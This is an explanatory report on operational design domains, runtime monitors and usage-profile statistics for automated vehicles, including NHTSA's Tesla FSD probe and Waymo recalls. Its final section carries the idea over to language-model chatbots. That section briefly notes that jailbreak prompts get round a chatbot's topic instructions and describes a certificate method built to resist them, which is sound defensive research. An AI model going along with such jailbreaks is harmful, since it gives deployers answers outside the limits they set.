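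A monitor can also give a probability instead of a yes or no. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, engineers trace each hazard of an automated parking system back to conditions that contribute to it, such as fog or poor light. A Bayesian network links these conditions to evidence about the system's learned object detector and its training data. Sensors supply the current conditions, and the network estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

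The estimate can be no more precise than the conditions it is based on. The paper divides fog into five bands, and one covers visibility from 60 to 244 metres. The shuttle's 100-metre limit falls inside that band, so a monitor that received only the band could not enforce the limit.

An engineer also needs to check the paper's decision trees, which redraw the domain's boundaries from simulated runs. For speeds above about 57 km/h in very heavy rain, one rule places visibility below 2.6 km inside the domain and better visibility outside it. The simulations may have included too few such runs to support a sensible rule.

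A monitor of this sort can check only the attributes that someone has listed. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes two other types of monitor for learned components. One checks for inputs that differ from the training data, and the other checks for signs that the model is making a mistake, such as a detected object that disappears between one camera frame and the next.

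The types can give different results for the same image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign that the developer never photographed would be inside the domain but unfamiliar.

Unfamiliarity is only a rough indicator of danger, because a model may handle an unusual image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs may also be a neural network with its own weaknesses. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their method for drawing domain boundaries because, in their setting, such a detector would need another ODD and more evidence that it works.

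### When the monitor and the vehicle share a camera

Multiplying the miss rate by the failure rate is valid only if the check is no more likely to miss the trips on which the shuttle would fail than other foggy trips. Suppose all the shuttle's failures in fog happen when a low sun lights up the fog and dazzles its camera. If the fog check uses the same camera, it might miss exactly those trips. If they make up 10% of foggy trips, the miss rate is the same as before, but the check stops only foggy trips that the shuttle would have completed safely. The rate is then 6.88 dangerous failures per million trips instead of 2.36, slightly worse than the 6.85 with no check.

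The plan based on two 1.5% claims has the same weakness. In the worst case, every miss coincides with a driving failure, and foggy trips could cause 66 times as many dangerous failures as the limit leaves room for.

According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), traditional safety monitors often assume that perception is reliable. For example, a monitor designed to brake whenever a pedestrian is within 10 metres will not brake if the system hasn't detected the pedestrian.

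The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating a possible case of shared failure in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view was impaired. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

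This is the pattern to expect when poor visibility disables both the driving function and the check on it. But nine crashes can't establish how often the warning fails, because nobody has counted the times it worked. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden other crashes. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine.

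The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to OECD's *US Regulators Probe Tesla FSD After Collisions Linked to AI System Failures* (2026). In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla which visibility conditions FSD cannot recognise. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue an alert. A regulator could ask the shuttle's developer the same questions. The developer would have better answers if the fog check used a separate visibility meter at the lowest point of the route.

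### Finding the conditions to watch for

A monitor is useful only if the developer knows which conditions cause trouble, and overall test results can hide those conditions. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) trained an object detector on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled driving images. They then sorted 10,000 test images by weather and time of day and counted how many of the pictured people the detector found.

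| Conditions | People | Found | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

Each estimate includes one hypothetical success and one hypothetical failure, which matters only for the smallest group. The result in fog is unlikely to be due to chance. A detector that finds 65% of people would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding five or fewer out of 22. This calculation assumes that the 22 cases are independent, but several may come from one image. A distant, half-hidden person also counts the same as someone directly in front of the car, so the counts are not rates of dangerous failure.

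The CUBICS method keeps a separate estimate for each combination of conditions and weights it by how often that combination occurs. When the weather is uncertain, it divides each result among the possible conditions by their probability. If fog is 80% likely, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a miss in fog and 0.2 of a miss in clear air.

Herd and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels by moving results from clear days into other groups. This distorted the estimates for rare conditions most. By their counts, moving 1% of the clear-day results into the fog group would raise that group's estimate from 25% to 51%.

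The fog check could corrupt the shuttle's records in the same way. With 2% false alarms, about four in five trips that the check labels as foggy would have no fog. If the developer let the shuttle drive on those trips as a test, its failure rate in fog would appear to be about 1 in 5,400 instead of the true 1 in 1,000. CUBICS also needs enough records in each group, and with many attributes, most combinations would have even fewer records than fog at dawn has.

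### When a component fails

A failure can take a vehicle outside its domain even if its surroundings don't change. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan et al., 2018) proposes narrowing the domain during operation. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell explains that the vehicle stores a description of its domain and, after a failure, modifies it to match what the system can still do.

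Suppose the shuttle's laser scanner fails and its cameras are good enough only in dry daylight at up to 10 km/h. The software then removes rain, darkness and higher speeds from the domain. On a dry afternoon the shuttle can slow down and finish its route, but in rain it is immediately outside its domain and has to stop.

This avoids unnecessary stops, but the developer needs evidence for every reduced domain. If any of five components can fail, there are five reduced domains for single failures and up to ten more for pairs. Colwell built the system on a research vehicle, showing that the idea is workable but not providing the evidence needed for each reduced domain. Mut, Sauter and colleagues have since worked on the same problem of keeping impaired systems safe in *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*.

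### The risk of stopping

When a vehicle leaves its domain, it usually performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over or stopping in its lane. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides the safety argument for a domain exit into three claims: the vehicle classifies the conditions correctly, recognises the exit, and carries out the manoeuvre. A good check for fog, for example, supports the first two claims but not the third.

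A vehicle may be in danger as soon as conditions change. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* considers an automated car that is following another at a safe distance when rain begins. The same gap may be too short on the wet road. The car can try to widen the gap, but it remains at risk until it does. The researchers set thresholds for braking capacity and for the time needed to become safe again, and use them to decide whether the car may continue or must stop.

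Stopping also has risks, particularly in fog, where other drivers may not see a stationary vehicle. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues showing that the timing of the manoeuvre and how the vehicle stops affect safety after a fault.

The shuttle's risk limit must also cover accidents caused by emergency stops. Suppose half of its foggy trips begin in clear air, and the check misses 10% of foggy trips, whether the fog is there at the start or appears later. Missed fog already brings the rate to 2.36 per million trips, which leaves 0.64 per million for accidents caused by stopping. The shuttle makes an emergency stop on about 1 trip in 440, so at most 1 stop in 3,500 may end in a dangerous failure. If the check also stops the shuttle by mistake on 2% of fog-free trips, that maximum falls to about 1 stop in 34,000. A more sensitive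 check would catch more fog but cause more mistaken stops.

If stopping on the lower road is more dangerous than finishing the trip in fog, the shuttle should keep going. A better fallback might be to drive slowly to the next lay-by, but the developer would then have to show that the shuttle can drive that far in fog, which is part of the requirement the developer hoped to drop.

Handing control to a person creates other hazards. In one of Warg's examples, an automated truck that is about to leave its domain prompts its driver to take over, and brakes to a stop in its lane if the driver doesn't. Warg lists three ways a handover can go wrong: the person and the system may have conflicting information about who is driving, one of them may have to take control unprepared, or the handover may take so long that neither is driving properly.

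The shuttle has no driver on board, but someone in a control room could steer it out of the fog. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* predicts that remote drivers will handle unpredictable events better than automation does, as long as the network connection is stable. Gaps in coverage can split their operating domain into disconnected areas. If the lower road has no signal, a remote driver can't steer the shuttle there, so the developer has to check coverage before relying on remote driving.

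## What fails when the usage statistics are wrong

The plan to park the campus shuttle in fog assumes that fog affects 0.5% of trips. Suppose the true figure is 2%, and the developer had counted the extra foggy trips as clear. If the sensor still misses 10% of foggy trips, the shuttle has 3.9 dangerous failures per million trips instead of 2.36, which is above the regulator's limit of 3. To meet the limit, the sensor could miss at most about 5.5% of foggy trips, compared with 23% if fog affected only 0.5% of trips.

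The test evidence is now too weak as well, even though the shuttle, its sensor and its declared domain haven't changed. Twelve tests in fog without a miss were enough to show a miss rate below 23%, but showing a rate below 5.5% takes 53. With only the original 12, the developer can't rule out a miss rate of 22%, which would mean about 6.4 dangerous failures per million trips.

With a 10% miss rate, the shuttle exceeds the limit once fog affects more than about 1.1% of trips. The developer therefore needs statistics good enough to show that fog is rarer than that.

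### How much a wrong profile can change the risk

The total variation distance measures how far apart two operational profiles are. If *P(c)* is the assumed share of trips in condition *c* and *P′(c)* is the true share, the distance is:

d = ½ Σ |P′(c) − P(c)|

This is the share of trips that would have to move from one condition to another to turn the assumed profile into the true one. Moving a trip changes its chance of a dangerous failure by at most the difference between the highest and lowest failure rates, so:

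error in risk ≤ d × (highest failure rate − lowest failure rate)

For the shuttle, *d* is 1.5%. A trip scheduled in fog has a 10% chance of going ahead and then a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous failure, or 100 per million overall. For a clear trip, the chance of a dangerous failure is 1 per million. The error is at most 0.015 × 99, or about 1.5 per million scheduled trips. The actual error reaches this maximum because the trips moved from the safest condition to the most dangerous one. If the developer had confused clear trips with rainy ones, the same 1.5% would have added only 0.14 per million.

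A wrong profile does the most damage where the system is weakest, and relaxing a requirement because the developer believes a condition is rare allows the system to be weak in that condition. For example, the developer could have kept the shuttle running in fog by reducing its dangerous failures to 2.3 per 10,000 foggy trips. If 2% of trips were foggy instead of 0.5%, those trips would cause 4.6 dangerous failures per million total trips instead of 1.15, which is over the limit even without counting failures in other weather.

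The bound requires a failure rate for every condition. If nobody has listed a condition, the developer can't assume the system ever handles it safely. If one trip in a million involves an unlisted condition, that could add up to one dangerous failure per million trips.

### Too few records, or records from one place

Suppose the 0.5% figure comes from a log of 400 trips, two of them in fog. The exact binomial upper limit at 95% confidence is about 1.6%, three times the observed share. If 1.6% of trips were in fog, the shuttle would have about 3.5 dangerous failures per million trips. If the trips are independent, a log of about 1,000 trips with five in fog would bring the upper limit below 1.1%.

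Larger logs can still omit conditions that matter. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million tickets would probably find no prize of $1 million or more. He expects automated vehicles to face a heavy tail, a huge number of rare events that are individually negligible but together too common to ignore.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 unusual hazards on the campus and each affects one trip in 100,000. Together they affect about 1% of trips. A log of 20,000 trips would contain about 180 of these hazards. The other 820 would affect about 0.8% of future trips, a larger share than the developer expects fog to affect. If the shuttle fails dangerously on one in 1,000 of those trips, the unlogged hazards add 8.2 dangerous failures per million trips.

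The developer can estimate this hidden share by dividing the number of hazards recorded exactly once by the number of trips, a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. In this example, about 164 hazards would appear exactly once, so the estimate is 164 ÷ 20,000, or about 0.8%. The estimate shows how often the shuttle will meet a new hazard, but not how dangerous that hazard will be.

More records don't help if they all come from months without fog. Suppose all the fog comes in autumn and the developer logs trips from January to June. At 200 trips a day, that is about 36,500 trips without fog, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.008% on the share of trips with fog. The true yearly share is 0.5%, which is 60 times higher. A developer who set the fog requirement from the 0.008% figure would allow the shuttle to fail on about 1.4% of foggy trips. At the true share, fog alone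 would cause 70 dangerous failures per million trips.

A log from one site has the same problem. If the university moves the shuttle to the river-valley campus, where 5% of trips are foggy, a 10% miss rate gives a rate of about 7.1 per million. No confidence interval calculated from the first campus's log would include 5%.

### Trips and conditions that are not independent

Fog usually lasts for more than one trip. Suppose each spell of fog covers 20 consecutive trips and one arrives about every 20 days. A log of 20,000 trips then has 100 foggy trips but only five spells of fog. Treating the trips as independent gives an upper limit of 0.59% on the share of foggy trips. If the developer instead divides the log into 1,000 blocks of 20 trips, five of them foggy, the limit is about 1.05%, only just below 1.1%, and the margin for chance is about six times as large.

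Survey statisticians use a formula for the number of independent records that a clustered sample is worth:

effective records = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of records, *m* is the number in each cluster, and ρ measures how alike the records within a cluster are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). For the shuttle's 20,000 trips in clusters of 20, ρ = 1 gives 1,000 effective records and ρ = 0.5 gives about 1,900.

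A developer can also model the clustering. Popov's 2026 talk, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, treats a trip as a path through a set of operating conditions. The vehicle spends a random length of time in each condition before moving to the next. This model requires data on how long conditions last and which ones follow each other, which a count of foggy trips doesn't provide.

Conditions can also cluster with each other. If condition A affects a share *p* of trips and condition B a share *q*, the share with both must lie between these limits:

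max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q)

Suppose low sun and wet paving each affect 5% of trips. If they were independent, they would coincide on 0.25% of trips, but the actual share could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. If the shuttle fails dangerously on 1 in 10,000 trips with both conditions, the combination causes 0.25 dangerous failures per million trips under independence, but 5 if the two always occur together. Accurate figures for each condition can therefore still leave the risk uncertain by more than the regulator's limit.

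If three conditions each occur on 5% of trips and are independent, all three occur together on 0.0125% of trips. If they always coincide, the figure is 5%, which is 400 times higher. The log may contain too few trips with all three conditions to show which figure is closer.

In an example from Koopman, a car has to distinguish a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign from a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. In the first case the car should stop and then drive on once the way is clear, but in the second it has to wait until the worker turns the sign. People, poles and stop signs would all be common in the car's training data, so a developer who checked for them one at a time would see no gap.

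### What the log leaves out

Trips logged under the same condition can differ in an important way that nobody recorded. Suppose again that the shuttle fails in fog only when the sun is low, which is the case on 10% of foggy trips, and that it fails on 1 in 100 of those trips. The university then changes the timetable so that half of the foggy trips run near sunrise. The failure rate in fog rises to 5 in 1,000, and the total rises to about 4.4 per million trips, even if the sensor still misses only 10% of foggy trips. A log that records only the weather would not show the change, because fog would still make up 0.5% of trips.

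Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. It had apparently not been trained on data from rain or construction zones, where such clothing is common. A profile that listed how often the system encountered pedestrians, but not what they wore, would have hidden the problem.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn against using records kept for monitoring or legal compliance to compare how safe systems are. For instance, California's reports on automated vehicles historically listed how often the system disengaged during tests on public roads. Developers tested in different places and under different conditions, so a low number could reflect easy roads. US crash reports have no matching record of exposure, such as miles driven, and several reports may describe the same crash.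 A developer who calculated a failure rate by dividing these crashes by an estimate of miles driven could get both the crash count and the mileage wrong.

### When the pattern of use changes

A usage profile that was right at launch can become wrong. The developer counted cyclists and concluded that at most 0.1% of them rode faster than 35 km/h. The resulting requirement allowed 1.14 dangerous failures per million trips involving these fast cyclists. If electric bikes become popular and the share of fast cyclists doubles every year, it could reach 0.8% after three years, which could lead to up to 9.1 such failures per million trips.

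Popov (2025) writes in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* that safety-critical industries usually review operating data at intervals of a year or longer, which he considers risky for automated vehicles. He also points out that an average safety target gives assessors a reason to concentrate on common conditions and put less work into unlikely ones. If the unlikely conditions become common, the system will often operate in the conditions that assessors examined least.

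Launching the system can change the usage profile. Suppose the 0.5% figure came from the old campus minibus, whose drivers cancelled three out of four trips in fog. If 200 of 10,000 scheduled trips were foggy, only 50 of those would appear in the log, along with the 9,800 others, so the logged share would be 0.5% when the true share was 2%. The shuttle attempts every scheduled trip unless its sensor detects fog, so replacing the drivers removes the cancellations that kept most foggy trips out of the log.

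Other people also adapt to the system. Suppose students stepped out in front of the minibus on one trip in 100, and the developer allows the shuttle 0.5 dangerous failures per million trips from this hazard. The shuttle is then allowed to fail in one of every 20,000 such encounters. If students learn that it always brakes and start to step out on one trip in 20, a shuttle with that failure rate will have 2.5 dangerous failures per million trips. The developer could not have learned this from the minibus logs, because the students had not yet encountered the shuttle.

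### Test results under a different profile

A wrong profile also weakens the evidence from tests. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) calculate what a test without failures can show if the mix of demands in use differs from the mix in the test. They developed the method for nuclear reactor shutdown systems, which respond to several classes of demand, such as different kinds of plant fault.

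Suppose a system has passed *nᵢ* tests of class *i* without a failure, and that class makes up a share *pᵢ* of demands in use. With confidence 1 − α, the probability of failure on demand is at most:

max(pᵢ ÷ nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

The maximum comes from the class with the fewest tests relative to its use. If the test has the same mix as actual use, *pᵢ ÷ nᵢ* is the same for every class and the formula gives the usual result, about 3 ÷ *N* at 95% confidence for *N* tests. If one class is *S* times as common in use as in the test, and no other class has a larger ratio, the limit rises by a factor of *S*. Discarding tests of the other classes until the remaining tests match the mix in actual use would give the same limit.

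Their numerical example has 3,000 tests in five classes:

| Class | Tests without failure | Share of tests | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% |

If use had matched the test, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would have been 1 in 1,000 demands. With the shares in the last column, the limit is 51 in 1,000 by the formula and 40 in 1,000 by an exact calculation. Under the formula, the 3,000 tests support the same limit as about 59 tests that matched those shares. Six tests without a failure show only that the system fails on at most 39% of class 3 demands, which hardly mattered while that class was rare.

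In this example, the formula overstates the exact limit by about a quarter, which is a conservative error. Bishop and Povyakalo show that an earlier formula by Ehrenberger gives about 2 in 1,000 for the same example, roughly a twentieth of the exact limit.

For the shuttle, a test of a million trips without a dangerous failure would support an upper limit of 3 dangerous failures per million trips if fog affected 0.5% of trips in both the test and actual use. If fog affects 2% of trips in actual use, the limit rises to 12 per million. The developer can bring it back to 3 per million with 15,000 extra foggy trips, which is only 1.5% more testing but would take about ten years at four foggy trips a day.

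### One failure rate or several

Bayesian assessments can also hide a change in the profile. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) compares two models updated on the same driving record. The single-rate model updates one accident rate from all miles, regardless of operating condition. The per-condition model updates a separate accident rate for each condition, as well as an estimate of how common each condition is.

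In his invented example, five cars drive 100 miles each without an accident. The table shows the expected accident rates per 1,000 miles and the expected shares of driving before and after those 500 miles.

| Condition | Rate before | Share before | Miles driven | Rate after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 10% | 127 | 4.7 | 22.8% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 10% | 123 | 2.2 | 22.2% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 40% | 109 | 1.2 | 24.8% |
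| 4 | 2.0 | 30% | 76 | 1.9 | 17.7% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10% | 65 | 2.1 | 12.5% |

The accident rate falls in every condition, as it should after accident-free driving. But the cars spent far more time than expected in condition 1, the most dangerous, so the average rate implied by these figures rises from 2.3 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles. If the share of time spent in each condition had stayed the same, the average would have fallen to 1.95.

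Before the drive, the assessor was 41% confident that the average failure rate was at most 2 per 1,000 miles. After the drive, that confidence rises to 56% under the single-rate model but falls to 36% under the per-condition model. Conservative Bayesian inference, which also uses a single rate, gives 54%. It allows for doubt about the initial estimate of the failure rate but not about the mix of conditions.

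If the cars instead have one accident in each of the first two conditions, conservative inference reduces the confidence to about 3 in 100,000, while the per-condition model still gives 34%. Popov considers the conservative result too extreme to be useful.

The example shows that accident-free driving can lower confidence in a vehicle's safety if it reveals a harder profile than expected. The size of the effect depends on assumptions Popov made for the illustration. He gave the initial profile the weight of only 100 miles, so 500 new miles outweighed it. He also treated the new miles as a sample of future use. If engineers had chosen difficult roads for a test, the miles driven there would be poor evidence about the profile, though still good evidence about the failure rates.

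Popov's model also assumes that experience in one condition reveals nothing about the others. This is probably too strict, since the same software fault could cause accidents in several conditions. The single-rate model assumes the opposite, that every mile is equally informative about every condition. This is much more dangerous when a requirement has been relaxed for one condition, because miles driven in easy conditions then substitute for the tests that are no longer required.

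### Two robotaxi recalls

Waymo recalled its robotaxis twice in the first half of 2026 over conditions that are uncommon on most trips. Neither official filing gives a cause, so readers have to infer from the events whether the company misjudged how often the conditions occur, defined its domain too broadly, or had a system that performed badly inside it.

The first recall covered 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the water swept the car into a creek. Another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in the city 16 days earlier.

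This was mainly a performance failure, since the car recognised the hazard but responded wrongly. The boundary was also too wide. On the day of the second incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. The filing contains no estimate of how often floods occur, so it gives no evidence that a wrong statistic led to the design.

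However, an average over the whole fleet would have been misleading. Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), so two incidents in 16 days amount to fewer than two per million trips. But both happened in San Antonio, where the risk for a car in heavy rain was far higher than the fleet average.

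The second recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The system had failed to recognise the zone, had prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both.

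The system's performance failed again, and so did the domain boundary, since the Phoenix construction was planned in advance and Waymo could have excluded those roads before the cars set out. Such events also cluster strongly, because one closed road can affect every car sent along it. These 13 happened on only three days, so treating them as independent would make an estimate of their frequency look about twice as precise as it is.

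Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May, began installing new software on 16 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. The new software did not end the problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred the cars from its freeways in November after a series of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo then stopped using freeways across the US. The company filed another recall over closed lanes and was still working on the remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that 4,488 vehicles were recalled.

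Arguing that construction zones are rare would not have helped Waymo, because a fleet of thousands of cars encounters them regularly and Waymo had no evidence that its cars handled them well enough.

### Allowing for a wrong profile

A developer can replace each share in the profile with a range. The imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley proposed in 1996, does this without requiring an initial guess about each condition. If a condition occurred on *nᵢ* of *N* trips, its expected share lies between:

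nᵢ ÷ (N + s) and (nᵢ + s) ÷ (N + s)

The constant *s* is the weight of the unknown initial opinion, measured in trips, and is usually 1 or 2. None of this weight counts towards the condition in the lower figure, and all of it does in the upper figure. With two foggy trips in 400 and *s* = 2, the range is 0.5% to 1%. If none of the 400 trips had been foggy, the range would be 0% to 0.5%, so the upper figure is above zero even for a condition that has never occurred.

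To find the highest expected risk, the developer assigns all of *s* to the condition with the highest failure rate. For the log with five foggy blocks out of 1,000, this raises the estimated share of fog to 0.7% and the estimated risk from 2.36 to about 2.56 per million trips. The calculation takes almost no computation, but the range reflects only uncertainty about the initial opinion. It omits the random variation that a confidence limit includes, and it can't correct for a log recorded in the wrong season.

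For errors of that kind, the developer can plan for the worst plausible profile. Designing for fog on 2% of trips means testing the fog sensor 53 times instead of 12. If each test needs a separate spell of fog and one comes only every 20 days, the extra tests turn out to be unnecessary but lengthen testing from eight months to almost three years. If fog does affect 2% of trips, a spell comes every five days and the 53 tests take nine months.

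Bishop and Povyakalo make a similar calculation for their example with 3,000 tests. With 300 more tests of class 3, a shift of up to 10 percentage points towards any one class raises the limit by a factor of at most 2.3. With 300 more in every class, or 1,500 in all, the same shift does not raise the limit. If the developer knew only that no class exceeded 50% of demands, the system would need about 1,500 tests in each class, or 7,500 in total. With no information about the profile, it would need about 15,000, because it would have to pass the full 3,000 in each class.

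Testing rare classes more often takes little extra work when engineers can simulate the demands. Bishop and Povyakalo consider a system with 50 very rare classes, where a minimum of five tests for each adds at most 250 tests to a programme of 4,600. Adding tests is harder for a shuttle developer who has to wait for real fog.

Monitoring after launch can reveal an error that the original log could not. If the true share of fog is 0.5%, the operator should see about five spells of fog in 100 days, and if it is 2%, about 20. Suppose the operator raises an alarm after ten or more spells in that time. If the spells are independent, there is a 3% chance of a false alarm when the true share is 0.5%, and a 99.5% chance of an alarm when it is 2%. Waiting for accidents would take much longer, because at 3.9 dangerous failures per million trips, a single shuttle making 200 trips a day would have one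 about every three and a half years.

The operator must count every scheduled trip, including those it cancels, and must measure fog with something other than the sensor used to decide whether to park. It should also run the alarm separately for each season, because combining the data would let a dry summer offset a bad autumn.

Fleet averages can hide a problem with one vehicle. Suppose four shuttles make equal numbers of trips and only the one on the lower road meets fog. If 2% of its trips are foggy, the fleet average is 0.5%. Popov proposes estimating each vehicle's profile from its own trips and the failure rates from the whole fleet, which has far more data. The manufacturer could then restrict only the vehicles whose conditions make the safety claim false. He demonstrates this on invented data because the accident databases he examined in the US, the UK and Germany were not detailed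 enough. A manufacturer would therefore have to collect the records itself.

When monitoring shows that a condition is too common, the operator has to withdraw the relaxation. The shuttle, for example, might have to stay parked all day whenever fog is likely, until the sensor has passed the 53 tests. If there is fog every five days, the university would lose at least a fifth of its trips. This loss is easier to accept if the developer and the regulator have agreed on the alarm level before launch.

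Waymo could restrict its whole fleet within a day of the flood because it owns the cars and controls where they drive. A manufacturer that has sold its vehicles may not be able to do this. Withdrawing the relaxation is also slow if the developer used it to leave out hardware. If the statistics turn out to be wrong, a shuttle built without sensors that work in fog can't immediately meet the original requirement.

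## Declared domains for language models and agents

A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Companies often use one for a narrow task even though it can also write code, draft contracts or discuss chemistry. Suppose a university health centre builds a chatbot on such a model to answer students' questions about minor illnesses and medicines. The centre might argue that nobody needs to test the chatbot's answers about law or chemistry because those subjects are outside its domain. To make this argument, the centre has to define the domain, keep the chatbot inside it, and know how often the chatbot fails there.

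### An operational design domain for AI

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending operational design domains from automated driving to AI in general. The probability and severity of a harm depend on what people use the system for. A wrong answer could kill someone asking about a dose of paracetamol but would not hurt someone asking about a football result. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that Khlaaf considers its risk impossible to assess until someone states the use. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Developers would likewise assess a model separately for each intended use.

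Her domain description has five categories:

- the application, such as health, law or finance
- the people involved, including users, people whose data the system processes, and anyone who checks its work
- the "vector", or the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the user interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race
- the organisation's assets, such as data, money and computing equipment

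Only the first two resemble the conditions in a vehicle's ODD. The others mainly help analysts think of hazards. The health centre could use the list to notice that its chatbot might give worse advice to students who write in a second language, but not to check automatically whether a question lies inside the domain.

Khlaaf also gives no frequencies for the categories and leaves estimating likelihoods to later research, because the design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Her proposal can therefore help a developer show that a hazard is absent from a stated use, but not that a hazard is rare.

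Khlaaf also warns against treating a system as safe just because it does what its developer intended. The health centre's chatbot might reassure worried students as planned, and some of them might then put off seeing a doctor.

### A certificate for staying on topic

The health centre can instruct its chatbot to refuse other subjects, but users can often get round such instructions with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mathematical limit on off-topic answers that holds for every possible prompt.

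They begin with a single answer *y*. If M(y|x) is the probability that the system gives exactly this answer to prompt *x*, an "atomic certificate" is a number ε_y for which:

M(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt *x*

A "domain certificate" guarantees that a model gives each answer in a set of forbidden answers with a probability of at most ε, whatever the prompt. The developer therefore needs no operational profile of the prompts, which is especially useful when users can type anything.

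Their method, VALID, uses two models. A capable general model L writes the answers. A much smaller guide model G, which has learned only from text inside the domain, estimates how probable each answer is without seeing the prompt. The system then works as follows:

1. The general model generates an answer *y* to prompt *x*.
2. The software calculates the answer's probability under each model, L(y|x) and G(y).
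3. It releases the answer if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y). Here *N* is the length of the answer in tokens (words or parts of words) and *k* is a threshold that the developer sets.
4. Otherwise it discards the answer and tries again. After *T* failed attempts, it declines to answer.

The limit follows from step 3. If the general model's probability for *y* is above 2^(kN) × G(y), the software never releases *y*. If it is at or below that value, each of the *T* attempts produces *y* with at most that probability. So:

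M(y|x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so a jailbreak that changes what the general model writes can't change how probable a given answer is under the guide.

In an example from Emde and colleagues, the general model gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it is not, so the general model's probability per token is 2 times the guide's for an on-topic answer and 10 times for an off-topic one. If the developer sets *k* = 2, the software allows a ratio of up to 4 per token, so it accepts only the on-topic answer. For an off-topic answer of 20 tokens and a single attempt, the certificate is (4 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁸.

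The team tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. With thresholds that wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic samples, 95% of the off-topic samples in each test had a limit below 1 in 10 billion. The table shows how stricter limits reduced the medical system's performance. That system combined a general model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and a guide with 184 million. An answer counts only if it is correct and the software accepts it.

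| Limit on each off-topic answer | Score on medical questions |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 47.7% |

Nobody can list every off-topic answer, so the team certifies a finite sample of them. The limit, ε, also applies to each answer separately. Emde and colleagues suggest that a company which handles 10 requests a second, and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year, needs an ε of about 1 in a billion. This is roughly right if only one answer is forbidden, but if 1,000 are, and each is exactly at the limit, the company could release up to 315 a year. The same dangerous instructions can take thousands of forms, so the total matters more than the limit for any one wording. Small allowances can add up in the same way when an analyst splits a driving scenario into rare pieces.

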